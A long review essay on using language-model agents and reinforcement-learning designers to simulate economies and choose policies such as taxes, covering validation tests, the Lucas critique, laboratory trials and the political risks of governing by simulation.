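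Language-model agents can also be better strategists than people. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose at random, but a player who spots a pattern in the opponent's moves can do better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had four models play the same 300-round games, against the same 15 computer opponents, as the people in their records. The strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, won more often than people did and beat opponents with more complicated patterns. Judging by the programs that AlphaEvolve fitted to the choices, both people and Gemini tried to predict the opponent, but Gemini may have won more because it tracked the opponent's behavior in more detail and also learned from what other moves would have earned.

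A population of such players would probably find tax loopholes that most residents would miss. The designer might then give up a simple tax that would have worked well, in order to block a trick that hardly anyone would try.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained to reason step by step become free riders in public goods games like DeepMind's investment game. A policy designer that tested equal sharing on these models would miss the cooperation that people typically show in the early rounds.

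LLM agents can be more honest than people when a mechanism asks what they want. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) studied mechanisms that assign people to places such as jobs or schools. Under two of them, the agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. Incentives alone don't explain this, because one mechanism under which lying can never help did not always get more honest reports than another under which it sometimes can.

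Sandholm's divorce example shows how simulating only honest agents could lead the search to a worse rule. The threat to burn the painting deters spouses from exaggerating how much they care about it, so it looks like pure waste when the agents are always honest. A designer would replace it with joint ownership and predict an expected joint benefit of about 37.3 instead of 32.5. But under that rule, real spouses who care a little do better by exaggerating, whatever the other spouse reports. If both always claim to care a great deal, they always end up with joint ownership, and the expected benefit is only 21.6.

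These differences are hard to correct with a single adjustment because the agents may be too selfish when contributing to a fund and too honest when reporting their preferences. A tax system depends on both kinds of behaviour.

### The same traders under different rules

Agents that behave realistically under one set of rules may not do so under another. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, changed only the rules of trade between four simulated buyers and four simulated sellers. The buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The greatest possible gain from trade is 120, from three trades.

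He compared five complete market rules, which differ in the order of moves, what traders can communicate and who can trade with whom:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers each choose one or pass.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name prices and sellers choose.
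- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time in random order, and each can accept an existing offer, post a new one or pass.
- In bilateral bargaining, a program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price.

The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the traders achieved.

| Market rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
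|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that posted the prices tended to make offers generous enough for the other side to accept.

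Some of the gap between the rules would appear with any traders. Random pairing sometimes matches the keenest buyer with the most expensive seller, so even perfect bargainers would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain on average. Gemini's 81% is close to the best possible result under bilateral bargaining, while Claude's traders achieved only 33.2% because they missed many trades that would have profited both sides.

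The differences between the columns would change a designer's choice of rule, even though the values and costs are the same in every case. The designer would choose the call market with three of the models playing the traders, and the continuous double auction with Claude. The continuous double auction is the worst of the five rules for Gemini.

Chupilkin did not run the markets with people, so the experiment can't show which model is most realistic. It does suggest that a model's realism under one rule doesn't reliably predict its realism under another. A researcher who tested Gemini only in the call market would wrongly expect it to trade very well in the double auction. A policy search makes this problem worse because it tries many rules and keeps the one with the best score. That rule may score well because it suits people or because it happens to suit the model.

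Details that people don't usually think of as rules can have similar effects. Li and Tao argue that the order in which agents act, and what each one can see, can decide a simulation's outcome. In the simulated Pokhara, about 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the program limited how many conversations an agent could join. Someone who knew only that the agents rarely managed to talk might have concluded that they were unsociable.

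### Simulated voters

Yan and colleagues simulated referendums on public transport in Chicago, with one language-model agent for each of the city's 77 communities. The agents chose among 27 policies, which combined three levels each of sales tax, bus fare and a fee for every car trip. Before voting, the agents saw a conventional travel model's predictions of travel times and costs under each policy. The researchers told each agent to think about its community's income, its spending on non-essentials and its access to everyday destinations.

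The researchers tried three ballots, in which agents could approve exactly five policies, approve as many as they liked, or rank five. In the ranked vote, a program repeatedly eliminated the policy with the fewest first choices and passed those votes to each agent's next choice, until one policy had a majority. With GPT-4o, the policy with a 1% sales tax, a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 driver fee won on all three ballots. When agents could approve any number of policies, their votes were more scattered, and some went to policies that were neither efficient nor fair according to the travel model.

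The ballot mattered less than the language model. The researchers repeated the ranked vote ten times in each of several versions.

| Voters | Winning policies (sales tax, fare, driver fee) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 77 communities | 1%, $0.75, $0.50 (10 wins) |
| GPT-4o, 77 communities with local data | 1%, $0.75, $0.50 (8 wins); 1%, $0.75, $1.00 (2 wins) |
| GPT-4o, one average resident | 1%, $0.75, $0.50 (8 wins); 1%, $0.75, $1.00 (2 wins) |
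| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77 communities | 0.5%, $0.75, $0.50 (6 wins); 1%, $0.75, $0.50 (4 wins) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77 communities with local data | 0.5%, $0.75, $0.50 (8 wins); 0.5%, $1.25, $0.50 (2 wins) |

With local data, the two models never chose the same policy. GPT-4o kept the existing sales tax, while Claude halved it. GPT-4o chose the same winning policies whether it simulated one average resident or 77 communities with local data, although the communities' votes varied more.

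Yan and colleagues compared the votes with the policies that the travel model rated best. The policy with the highest total utility and the one that was best for the worst-off traveller both had a 1.5% sales tax, which was higher than the agents favoured. The researchers find it reassuring that the policy that won with GPT-4o was close to the best combinations of total utility and fairness. But many of the 27 policies were also close, so this wasn't a demanding test.

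The comparison also can't show whether the agents voted as Chicagoans would, because the study included no real ballots. The researchers began with the problem that planning models often recommend policies the public doesn't want. If the agents had agreed perfectly with the travel model, they would have added nothing to it. When they disagree, only real votes can show which is closer to public opinion.

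### Wrong votes and wrong forecasts

In the full loop, the vote sets the designer's objective, so errors in the simulated preferences lead it to optimise for the wrong goal. Errors in the simulated behaviour lead to inaccurate predictions of what each tax will do, even when the goal is right.

Suppose the town's residents would have voted to maximize the poorest household's income, but their simulated copies vote to maximize total income. The designer recommends no tax and predicts a total income of 180,000, with 20,000 going to the poorest household. A year later, the council finds that both predictions were exactly right. But it can't tell from the accounts that the poorest household could have had 31,250, or that the residents wanted this.

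A wrong forecast is much easier to notice. In the earlier example of the 100% tax, the simulated households work the same hours at any tax rate, and the council can compare the 60,000 forecast for the poorest household with the 30,000 it actually gets.

When one language model plays the same people as both voters and workers, the same bias can distort both their votes and their work. If the model underestimates how much people dislike taxes, its voters will support a high rate and its workers will accept it, so the tax will look both popular and harmless in the simulation. Using different models for the two roles would make a shared bias less likely.

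The transit study separated the roles by using the travel model to predict behaviour and the language models to vote. But the agents voted on the travel model's predictions, so an error in the forecast could still affect the vote. For example, if the travel model overestimated how much a higher tax would speed up the buses, the agents might support a tax they would otherwise reject. A vote on general objectives is less exposed to such errors, because a resident can decide to put the poorest household first without seeing a forecast for any particular tax.

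## Testing whether a policy found in simulation works on real people

A simulator that is slightly wrong about every tax can still be useful to a council. But the more taxes the designer tries, the more likely it is that the best score is partly due to an error in the simulator.

### Why the winning policy looks better than it is

Suppose a designer scores 100 taxes that are all equally good. Each score contains a random error, because the simulated households have better luck in some runs than in others. The errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of the scores are within 5 points of the truth. The designer keeps the tax with the highest score, and that score is too high by about 12.5 points on average. With 10 taxes it would be too high by about 7.7 points, and with 1,000 by about 16.2.

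Some taxes are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true quality of the taxes also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner of 100 will score about 17.7 points above the average tax but will actually be about 8.9 points better. The search was worth doing, but a council that promised a 17.7-point improvement could expect to deliver only about half of it.

Scoring the winning tax again in fresh runs removes this exaggeration. The designer can also run every tax four times from the start, which halves the error in each average and cuts the exaggeration from 12.5 points to about 6.3.

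Fresh runs don't help if the simulator makes the same mistake every time. In the first section's example, the programmers assumed that households work the same amount at any tax rate.

| Flat tax rate | Forecast for the poorest household | What it really gets | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 25% | 30,000 | 26,250 | 3,750 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 50,000 | 31,250 | 18,750 |
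| 100% | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The designer picks the 100% tax, where the error is largest, and every new run predicts 60,000 again. If the town has no tax now, the simulator also reproduces its current economy perfectly, so checking it against the town's accounts wouldn't reveal the error. A second simulator, built by other people on different assumptions, might expose the error if its builders didn't make the same one.

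### The Lucas critique

The council could try to avoid such guesses by estimating people's reactions from past data. But the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's behaviour depends on which rules they expect, so their past reactions may not predict how they would react to a new policy. This objection is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose the town has alternated for years between a 20% tax and a 30% tax. Households have noticed, and they put off some of their work until the low-tax years, when they earn 10% more than in the high-tax years. Half of this difference is postponed work. Under a permanent tax, households would have no better year to wait for, so each percentage point of tax would reduce their incomes by only 0.5%. An analyst would conclude from the accounts that each point reduces incomes by 1%, and another twenty years of the same alternating taxes wouldn't correct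 the mistake. A designer that relied on the analyst's figure would overestimate people's reactions by a factor of two and, as in the earlier example, choose a 25% tax for the poorest household instead of a 75% tax.

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) describe the problem as a lack of counterfactual data. Records show how people behaved under the policies that governments chose, but not how they would have behaved under others. Simulating households that adapt to each new tax only partly solves this, because real households may adapt differently.

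### Six kinds of test

Researchers can check a simulation, or the policy it produced, in several ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: the simulated people seem human | The simulation has no obvious faults | Whether real people would make the same choices |
| Known patterns: the simulation reproduces facts the researchers already had | It can fit the economy under existing rules | Whether it fits for the right reasons |
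| Held-out data: it predicts records the researchers did not use to build it | It can forecast behaviour under rules like those in the records | What people do under a new kind of rule |
| Robustness audit: the result survives changes to details that shouldn't matter | The result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice | Whether the result is true |
| Laboratory play: paid people play under the policy | How people respond to the policy in a game | Whether the game resembles the economy |
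| Field trial: some real towns or organisations adopt the policy | What the policy did there | What it would do elsewhere, later or on a larger scale |

The order is only rough, because a robustness audit needs no data about people. A simulation could pass one easily and still forecast badly.

### Plausible agents

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg of 35 studies that used language-model agents. Fifteen of those studies tested their simulations only for plausibility.

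Li and Tao write that researchers often present a few selected transcripts, say little about how much the results vary between runs, and make few comparisons with simpler methods. A reader can't tell how many runs went wrong.

A slightly stricter version checks whether agents react in the right direction. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic. At levels of 60, 90 and 100 on an index of how strict the government's restrictions were, the simulated share of people staying at home was 73%, 93% and 95%. These results are plausible, since stricter rules should keep more people at home and the effect should level off near 100%. But 50%, 70% and 75% would have been just as plausible, and might lead a designer weighing lost business against infections to choose a different policy.

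### Predicting what happened next

Trott and colleagues, some of whom also built the AI Economist, fitted a simulation of the pandemic to American data. It has 51 state-level governments, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C. Each decides how strict its restrictions are. Stricter restrictions slow infections but raise unemployment. The federal government, as designer, can pay everyone up to $55 a day. These payments replace some of the lost income, so a state may accept stricter rules. The federal government and the states all learn their policies through reinforcement learning.

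The researchers built the simulation with data from 2020. To test it, they entered the restrictions that states had imposed and compared its forecasts with what happened up to April 2021. After adjusting for population, the simulation explained 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% of the variance in deaths, compared with 80% and 39% for the 2020 data. Judging the simulation only by its fit to 2020 would have led to too much confidence in its unemployment forecasts.

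Trott and colleagues then replaced the real policies with learned ones, starting in March 2020. The learned policies were stricter at first and relaxed sooner. In the simulation, fewer people died, but average unemployment was higher. Federal payments came to about $35 billion instead of $630 billion. The federal government scored 4.7% better than under the real policies on a measure that weighs deaths against economic output, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments scored better on their own measures.

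The successful forecasts offer only limited support for that 4.7%, because they tested the simulator under the restrictions states had imposed, and nobody has data on what would have happened under the learned ones. In the simulator, a given level of restrictions always has the same effect on infections, but the researchers acknowledge that people may tire of restrictions and stop complying. If they do, a relation estimated from the first year will be wrong for a different sequence of rules, which is the problem Lucas described. The simulator also leaves out infections that cross state lines. The learned policies had the benefit of hindsight too, because the researchers trained them in a simulator built from data that no government had in March 2020.

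The policies were simple formulas, so the researchers could read them and find a problem that the scores didn't show. The formulas relaxed restrictions partly because time had passed, regardless of infection levels. This works if every simulated pandemic follows a similar timeline, but it could do great harm in a pandemic with a late second wave. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner could make the designer rely less on the date or ignore it.

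Koaik and colleagues used a language model instead of equations. Ten simulated residents estimated how likely they were to do things such as go to work, shop or visit a park. A formula fitted to a year of real data turned their answers into forecasts for six kinds of place, including people's homes. The researchers then compared the forecasts with Google's records for ten later dates. The average error was 25.8 percentage points, 20.7% lower than the 32.5 points for a standard statistical method.

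The agents' lower average error depends on workplaces, where they were wrong by 7.6 points and the statistical method by 70.5. The agents also did better for parks and for shops and leisure, but worse for groceries, public transport and time at home. Without workplaces, their average error would be 29.4 points, compared with 24.9 for the statistical method. Much of the agents' accuracy also came from the fitted formula, since their unadjusted answers had an average error of 78.3 points. The researchers list an even simpler method, which predicts that tomorrow will be the same as today, but don't report how it did.

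### Scoring simulations against policy records

Le and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,233 laws, rules and other policy documents, mostly about AI. It tests how well a simulation predicts whether a proposal will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. The simulation may use only information from before the decision. People annotated 679 cases from sources such as legislative records, lobbying disclosures and company filings.

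One part of the benchmark tests whether it helps to simulate each group separately. In one version, a language model read the whole case and predicted every group's outcome at once. In another, a separate agent represented each group, such as chipmakers or a regulator. The first version scored 0.77 out of 1 at predicting who would gain and who would lose, and the second scored 0.65. Letting the agents exchange messages over three rounds raised their score to 0.70. These models had no extra training for the task, and training a small model on past cases improved its predictions. Still, the results suggest that a simulation with more interacting agents isn't necessarily more accurate.

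The researchers also tried very simple baselines. One predicted whether a proposal would pass using only its jurisdiction, and achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on proposals that passed and proposals that failed) of 0.86. A language model given the proposal itself scored 0.80. Adding earlier events raised this to 0.89, only 0.03 above the jurisdiction baseline.

A simulation can also predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. In one case, agents representing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on a US federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Both companies did contribute, Nvidia $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. But the record shows that six firms made separate commitments to the programme, whereas the agents had proposed a deal between two companies. A government that wanted to encourage more contributions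 would draw the wrong lesson from the simulation.

Another weakness of old records is that a language model may have read about the outcome during training. Le and colleagues therefore used a model whose training data end in September 2021 as their main predictor for later cases. They have also recorded 68 predictions about pending proposals, to be scored after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

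This benchmark scores only whether a policy helps or harms each group, but a tax designer would also need to know by how much. The policies it covers are ones that people in government thought of, and a search may produce policies quite unlike them.

### Changing details that shouldn't matter

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a simulation's results can depend heavily on details like whether the programmers described each household in a paragraph or a list. The best tax for a town shouldn't depend on such details.

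In one experiment, researchers had pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. The researchers told every agent that it was strategic and wanted the highest payoff, but they varied the formatting of this description. With GPT-5.2, agents given a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given plain prose. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only about 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2.

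Other details, such as how the program displayed the results of earlier rounds, made little difference. The researchers could not have discovered the problem by testing only DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check each claim with several models.

They also distinguish changes in how a program presents a situation from changes in the situation itself. If a conclusion changes when the program presents the same information as a list instead of a paragraph, the conclusion is about the program, not people. In a second simulation, of 100 social-media users arguing about AI regulation, showing each user 10 posts instead of 5 led users to interact slightly more with others who shared their views. Real platforms could differ in this way, so this kind of change limits where a conclusion applies.

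Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A simulation used only to suggest an idea for further study needs a few checks, while one used to recommend a policy needs the most. They answer the objection that every scientific method is sensitive to researchers' choices by arguing that other fields have standard ways of checking for this, while there are none for simulations with language models. They concede that testing everything is impractical, and ask researchers to test the details most likely to affect their conclusion and list those they left untested.

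An audit of a policy search should test the rival policies as well as the winner. Suppose the town's council combines three ways of describing households with four language models, which makes 12 versions of the simulation. Repeating the whole search in each version would take a lot of computing, but the council could test its five best taxes in all of them. If a 75% tax comes first in 11 versions, the choice of version hardly matters. If it comes first only in the version the designer searched in, it probably won because of a quirk of that version.

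Trott and colleagues ran a similar check on their pandemic policies by making infections and unemployment respond more strongly or more weakly to restrictions than they had estimated from the data. The learned policies still outperformed the real policies in most combinations, but not in some of the more extreme ones. This makes it less likely that the 4.7% gain depends on a small error in those two estimates. The check doesn't cover what would happen if people grew tired of restrictions, because the researchers varied only the numbers in the equations, not the equations themselves.

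### Paying people to live under the AI Economist's tax

Laboratory play puts real people in the simulated economy in place of the simulated ones. DeepMind ran tests of this kind when it had people vote on mechanisms in the investment game. Zheng and colleagues also tested the AI Economist's taxes with real players and reported the experiment in the 2020 version of their paper.

Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, played Gather-Trade-Build in groups of four. They played five-minute games, each with a different tax policy: no tax, US federal rates, the Saez schedule or a schedule from the AI designer. Participants earned about $11 for half an hour's work, and part of that pay depended on how well they did.

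The researchers had to change the game for human players. None of the trading screens they tried was easy enough to use, so they removed trade. Moving and collecting materials no longer took effort, while building a house took 50% more. People also earned much less than the simulated workers had, so the researchers divided the income thresholds for the tax brackets by three. Otherwise the higher rates would have applied to almost nobody.

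On equality times productivity, the designer's tax did about as well as the Saez schedule and the US federal rates, though it had beaten the Saez schedule by 16% in the simulation. Only its lead over having no tax was statistically significant. On income-weighted utility, it did significantly better than all three alternatives. The two results come from different batches of games, 51 in the first and 60 in the second.

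A tax learned entirely from simulated workers did no worse than the alternatives when tested on real people, which is encouraging. But the result is hard to interpret because the experiment removed trade. Zheng and colleagues had attributed much of the Saez formula's weakness to trade, and the experiment could not test that explanation.

Choices about the data could also have affected the comparison. The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because the players together earned fewer than 1,000 coins, which often meant that somebody had lost their connection or stopped playing. But a tax that discourages work would also lower earnings, so this rule would remove some of the evidence against it. The researchers also mention that taxes from designers with more randomness in their choices worked less well with people. If they learned this by trying several of the designer's taxes on people,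 the one they reported may have done well partly by luck.

Some people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. This lowered everyone's earnings, and Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trade was partly responsible. A designer trained on workers who never block each other isn't rewarded for finding a tax that discourages blocking.

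### Keeping a common pool alive

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on Democratic AI, report a stronger laboratory result in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. In their game, four players share a pool that holds at most 200 units. In each round, a mechanism divides some or all of the pool among the players. They keep as much as they like and return the rest, which grows by 40% when it goes back into the pool. If the players receive all 200 units and return about 143, the pool fills up again, so they can keep 57 between them every round. If they keep everything, they earn 200 units once and the game ends.

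The researchers started with three simple mechanisms. One gives everyone an equal share, one gives players shares in proportion to what they returned in the previous round, and a mixed one averages the two. As in the investment game, equal shares encourage free riding. Proportional shares punish it too harshly, because a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, and so can never return anything again.

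The AI designer's objective was the players' total earnings. It trained on behaviour clones of people who had played several hundred earlier games under various mixtures of equal and proportional shares. Then 160 new groups of four played 40 rounds for money, with 40 groups under each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games in which all four players lasted | Inequality of earnings (Gini) |
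|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI designer's | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

(The article gives the 55% as a share of the games that lasted. With 40 games, the figure works only as a share of all of them.)

Players earned about 150% more in total under the AI's mechanism than under the proportional one, the best of the other three, and their earnings were more equal. The equal and mixed mechanisms had less inequality mainly because their pools usually ran out, which left everyone with little.

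The clones had predicted these results closely. The ranges of outcomes in the clone and human games overlapped for total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. The most informative case is the AI's own mechanism, because nobody had played under it when the researchers trained the clones. Clones trained on play under other rules could easily have misled the designer, as Lucas would have warned, but people behaved much as the clones had. It probably helped that the earlier players had experienced many different mixtures, a wider range than a government's tax records usually cover.

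The AI's mechanism shared the pool more equally when it was full and rewarded generous players when it was low. If someone returned nothing, it usually shut them out for one to five rounds, then gave them a large amount to encourage them to take part again. The researchers turned the main idea into a rule that people can read:

equal part = (units in the pool / 200)²²

The rule divides this fraction of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. When the pool is full, the rule shares all of it equally, so a player who returned nothing still gets 50 units. That player gets about 15 units when the pool holds 190, about 4 when it holds 180, and less than a tenth of a unit when it holds 150. The researchers chose the exponent by trying many values on the clones.

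In a second experiment, this simple rule and the AI's mechanism both produced higher earnings than proportional shares. Earnings did not differ significantly between the two, but they were more equal under the simple rule. The researchers then trained a new AI designer on clones that had learned from 453 more groups, and tested its mechanism and the simple rule in 80 groups each. The new mechanism produced somewhat higher earnings, but the simple rule again produced more equal ones. A council might therefore use AI to find a good rule, then adopt a version that residents can understand.

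Players also preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. This may be partly because players under the simple rule read how it worked, while those under the AI's mechanism read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The ratings therefore don't show which rule people would prefer if they knew equally little about both. Still, being able to explain a rule is an advantage for a government.

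People might also have found ways to exploit the mechanism with more practice. To check this, Koster and colleagues had 80 more groups play three games in a row, under either the new AI mechanism or proportional shares. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI mechanism and fell under proportional shares. These early results are encouraging, but three games give people far less practice than taxpayers get over a working life.

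The participants all came from the UK and the US, and the researchers collected no information about age, gender or income. They also excluded the roughly 10% of games in which somebody dropped out. Players may be more likely to leave if a mechanism has shut them out, in which case the results understate the harm done by exclusion. More fundamentally, the designer had trained on exactly the game that people later played, so the experiment shows that the clones were a good model of the players but does not test whether the game is a good model of a fishery or a tax system.

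### From the laboratory to a town

A field trial would test the policy and the model of the economy together. For example, a region could randomly choose which towns adopt the new tax and compare them with the rest. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Koster and colleagues ran such a trial. Koster and colleagues suggest starting where experiments are safe and data already exist, such as queues in an amusement park or rewards for contributing to an online community.

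Trials that compare whole towns need many of them to give a clear answer. Suppose income growth varies between similar towns with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, even when their taxes are the same. With ten towns in each group, the tax would have to change income growth by at least 5 points for the trial to have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Many worthwhile taxes would have smaller effects.

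The Lucas critique applies to trials too. If households know that a high tax will last only a year, they can put off work until it ends, so the trial will exaggerate how much a permanent tax discourages work. High earners can also avoid the tax by moving to a town outside the trial, which they couldn't do if every town in the region adopted it. The region could reduce the incentive to delay work by committing to the tax for ten years, but it would then have to keep the tax that long even if it turned out to be bad.

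A single town that adopts a new tax in each voting round can still learn something if it publishes the designer's forecast before the tax takes effect. Suppose the designer predicts that raising the tax from 25% to 45% will raise the poorest household's income from 26,250 to 29,450, but it rises only to 27,000. The council then has a reason to find out why before raising the tax to 65%. It would also need to know what happened in similar towns that kept their old tax, because something else, such as a factory closure, could have caused the shortfall.

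## Political and ethical risks of governing by simulation

Even if the town's forecasts prove accurate, residents may have good reason to object to the tax. Somebody chose which objectives to put on the ballot and which assumptions to put in the simulator, and residents didn't vote on those choices.

### Deciding the result before the vote

In Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, voters choose from a "predefined" set of social welfare functions. Suppose the officials who write the town's ballot dislike taxes. They offer two objectives, the town's total income and the income of the middle household, which sounds like a choice between growth and ordinary families. On the first section's assumptions, the results are:

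| Flat tax rate | Total income of the town | Income of the middle household |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180,000 | 40,000 |
| 25% | 157,500 | 39,375 |
| 50% | 135,000 | 37,500 |
| 75% | 112,500 | 34,375 |
| 100% | 90,000 | 30,000 |

Both objectives lead to no tax, so the officials get what they want however people vote. If the ballot had included the income of the poorest household as an objective, residents could have chosen a 75% tax.

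The programmers have similar power. If they assume that each percentage point of tax lowers incomes by 2% instead of 0.5%, the poorest household also does best with no tax, and even a fair ballot makes no difference. They can do this honestly, since experts can disagree widely about such figures. Whoever chooses the voting rule can also affect the result, for example by setting the order of votes when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

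Zhang and colleagues' definition allows the designer's own preferences to enter the vote, so a government could satisfy it while ignoring every resident's ballot. They mention auctions, where the objective may be the seller's revenue alone, regardless of what participants want.

One defence of the method is that finance ministries also decide which options to present and which forecasting model to trust, often in private, whereas automated search requires someone to write these choices as code. If the council publishes the code, its opponents can rerun the search with a different ballot or assumption.

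Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public should have a say much earlier. They discuss AI development in general, and propose that people decide collectively whether to use a system at all, what data to train it on, what it should optimise and what tests it must pass. For numerical limits, such as the largest forecast error residents would accept, they suggest taking the median of people's answers, which limits the effect of exaggeration.

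Someone still has to draw up the list of options for these earlier votes. Bachmann and colleagues suggest leaving these questions to a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts. This only moves the problem back a step, but it makes it harder for one office to control every stage. They also point out that a system can treat everyone equally by ignoring everyone. The town could check for this by running the search for every possible result of the vote. If the recommended tax is always the same, the vote has no effect.

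### Simulated citizens in place of real ones

A council that finds votes slow and expensive might ask simulated residents instead. Zhang and colleagues' framework allows AI voters, and *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "proxy citizens", language models that represent people or groups in civic processes. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation in urban planning, notes that venture-funded firms already sell "synthetic audiences" to predict how the public will react to a proposal. It cautions that these audiences have not been shown to reproduce the full range of real people's preferences.

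*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated citizens against a real public decision. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The panel answered surveys before receiving information, after studying the arguments, and after a three-day discussion. For each of six language models, the researchers used the records of real survey respondents to build 498 agents that matched the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's description gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

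The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Agents, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six sets of agents ended with a majority for halting it. A government relying on the agents would have drawn the opposite conclusion about what its citizens wanted.

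In a separate experiment on environmental and family policy, the debates looked convincing. Agents answered one another's points, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. However, in five of the six models, groups reached nearly the same final positions when each agent could see only its own earlier remarks. An official reading the transcripts could easily mistake these changes of position for persuasion.

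Jang and colleagues got closer to the real panel's final result by telling each agent how its respondent had first answered, mostly because the agents then kept that position. But a council that already has everyone's answers has less need for simulated residents. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because the real session also had moderators, expert presentations and time for questions.

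*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that even an accurate simulation could weaken public participation by making a political question look technical. How much total income the town should give up for its poorest household is a question about what residents owe one another. Once this amount appears as a parameter in a model, authority shifts to the people who built and funded the model. Councillors who can't examine its assumptions have to defer to those people.

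One of Luo and colleagues' three preconditions is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. They think affected communities should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, and that asking for comments on the results is not enough. If the results conflict with what the community reports from experience, the developers should treat this as a failure of the model. They also expect participation to improve accuracy, because people can spot mistakes about their own lives that technical reviewers miss.

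Meeting these demands is expensive, and the cost of consultation is one reason for wanting simulations. Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use of agents, to generate arguments for people to read. Their agents produced varied reasons on both sides, and a planner could read them to prepare for a public meeting. The researchers had no data to test whether real people would make the same arguments. But a missing argument does little damage if the meeting still takes place, because a resident can raise it there.

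### People the records leave out

In their pandemic simulation, Trott and colleagues assume that unemployment, the disease and government policy affect everyone the same way. They did so because detailed data on different groups weren't readily available, and they say that representing diversity is necessary before anyone uses the technology in practice. A designer using such a simulator can't detect when a policy with a good average result ruins a small group.

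More data may not solve the problem if the records reflect past mistreatment. Suppose the town's welfare office has turned newcomers away for years. The records contain few claims from newcomers, so the simulated newcomers rarely claim housing aid either. In the designer's simulation, closing the office in their district therefore harms almost no one. If the council closes it, newcomers claim even less, and the next simulator is built with this as their normal behaviour.

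Luo and colleagues argue that nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, because discrimination gains legitimacy when it appears to come from a neutral method. Even a result that everyone calls provisional can become the baseline for later models once it is in the official record. They would bar these simulations from a significant role in policy unless the community has helped produce the data and the developers have checked the model against the community's own reports and disclosed what variation it can't capture. If that is impossible, they say, the developers should restrict the simulation to other groups and state the restriction prominently.

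This restriction works better for policies that can vary by district than for those that apply to everyone. A city can simulate bus use in the districts it understands and consult people directly in the rest. But an income tax applies to newcomers whether or not the simulator includes them, and a designer that leaves them out will choose a tax that suits everyone else. The council would have to collect better information from newcomers or decide on the tax without relying on the simulation.

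### The same simulator with a different goal

Officials could replace the designer's objective, such as the income of the poorest household, with the revenue collected from people who are unlikely to complain, and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

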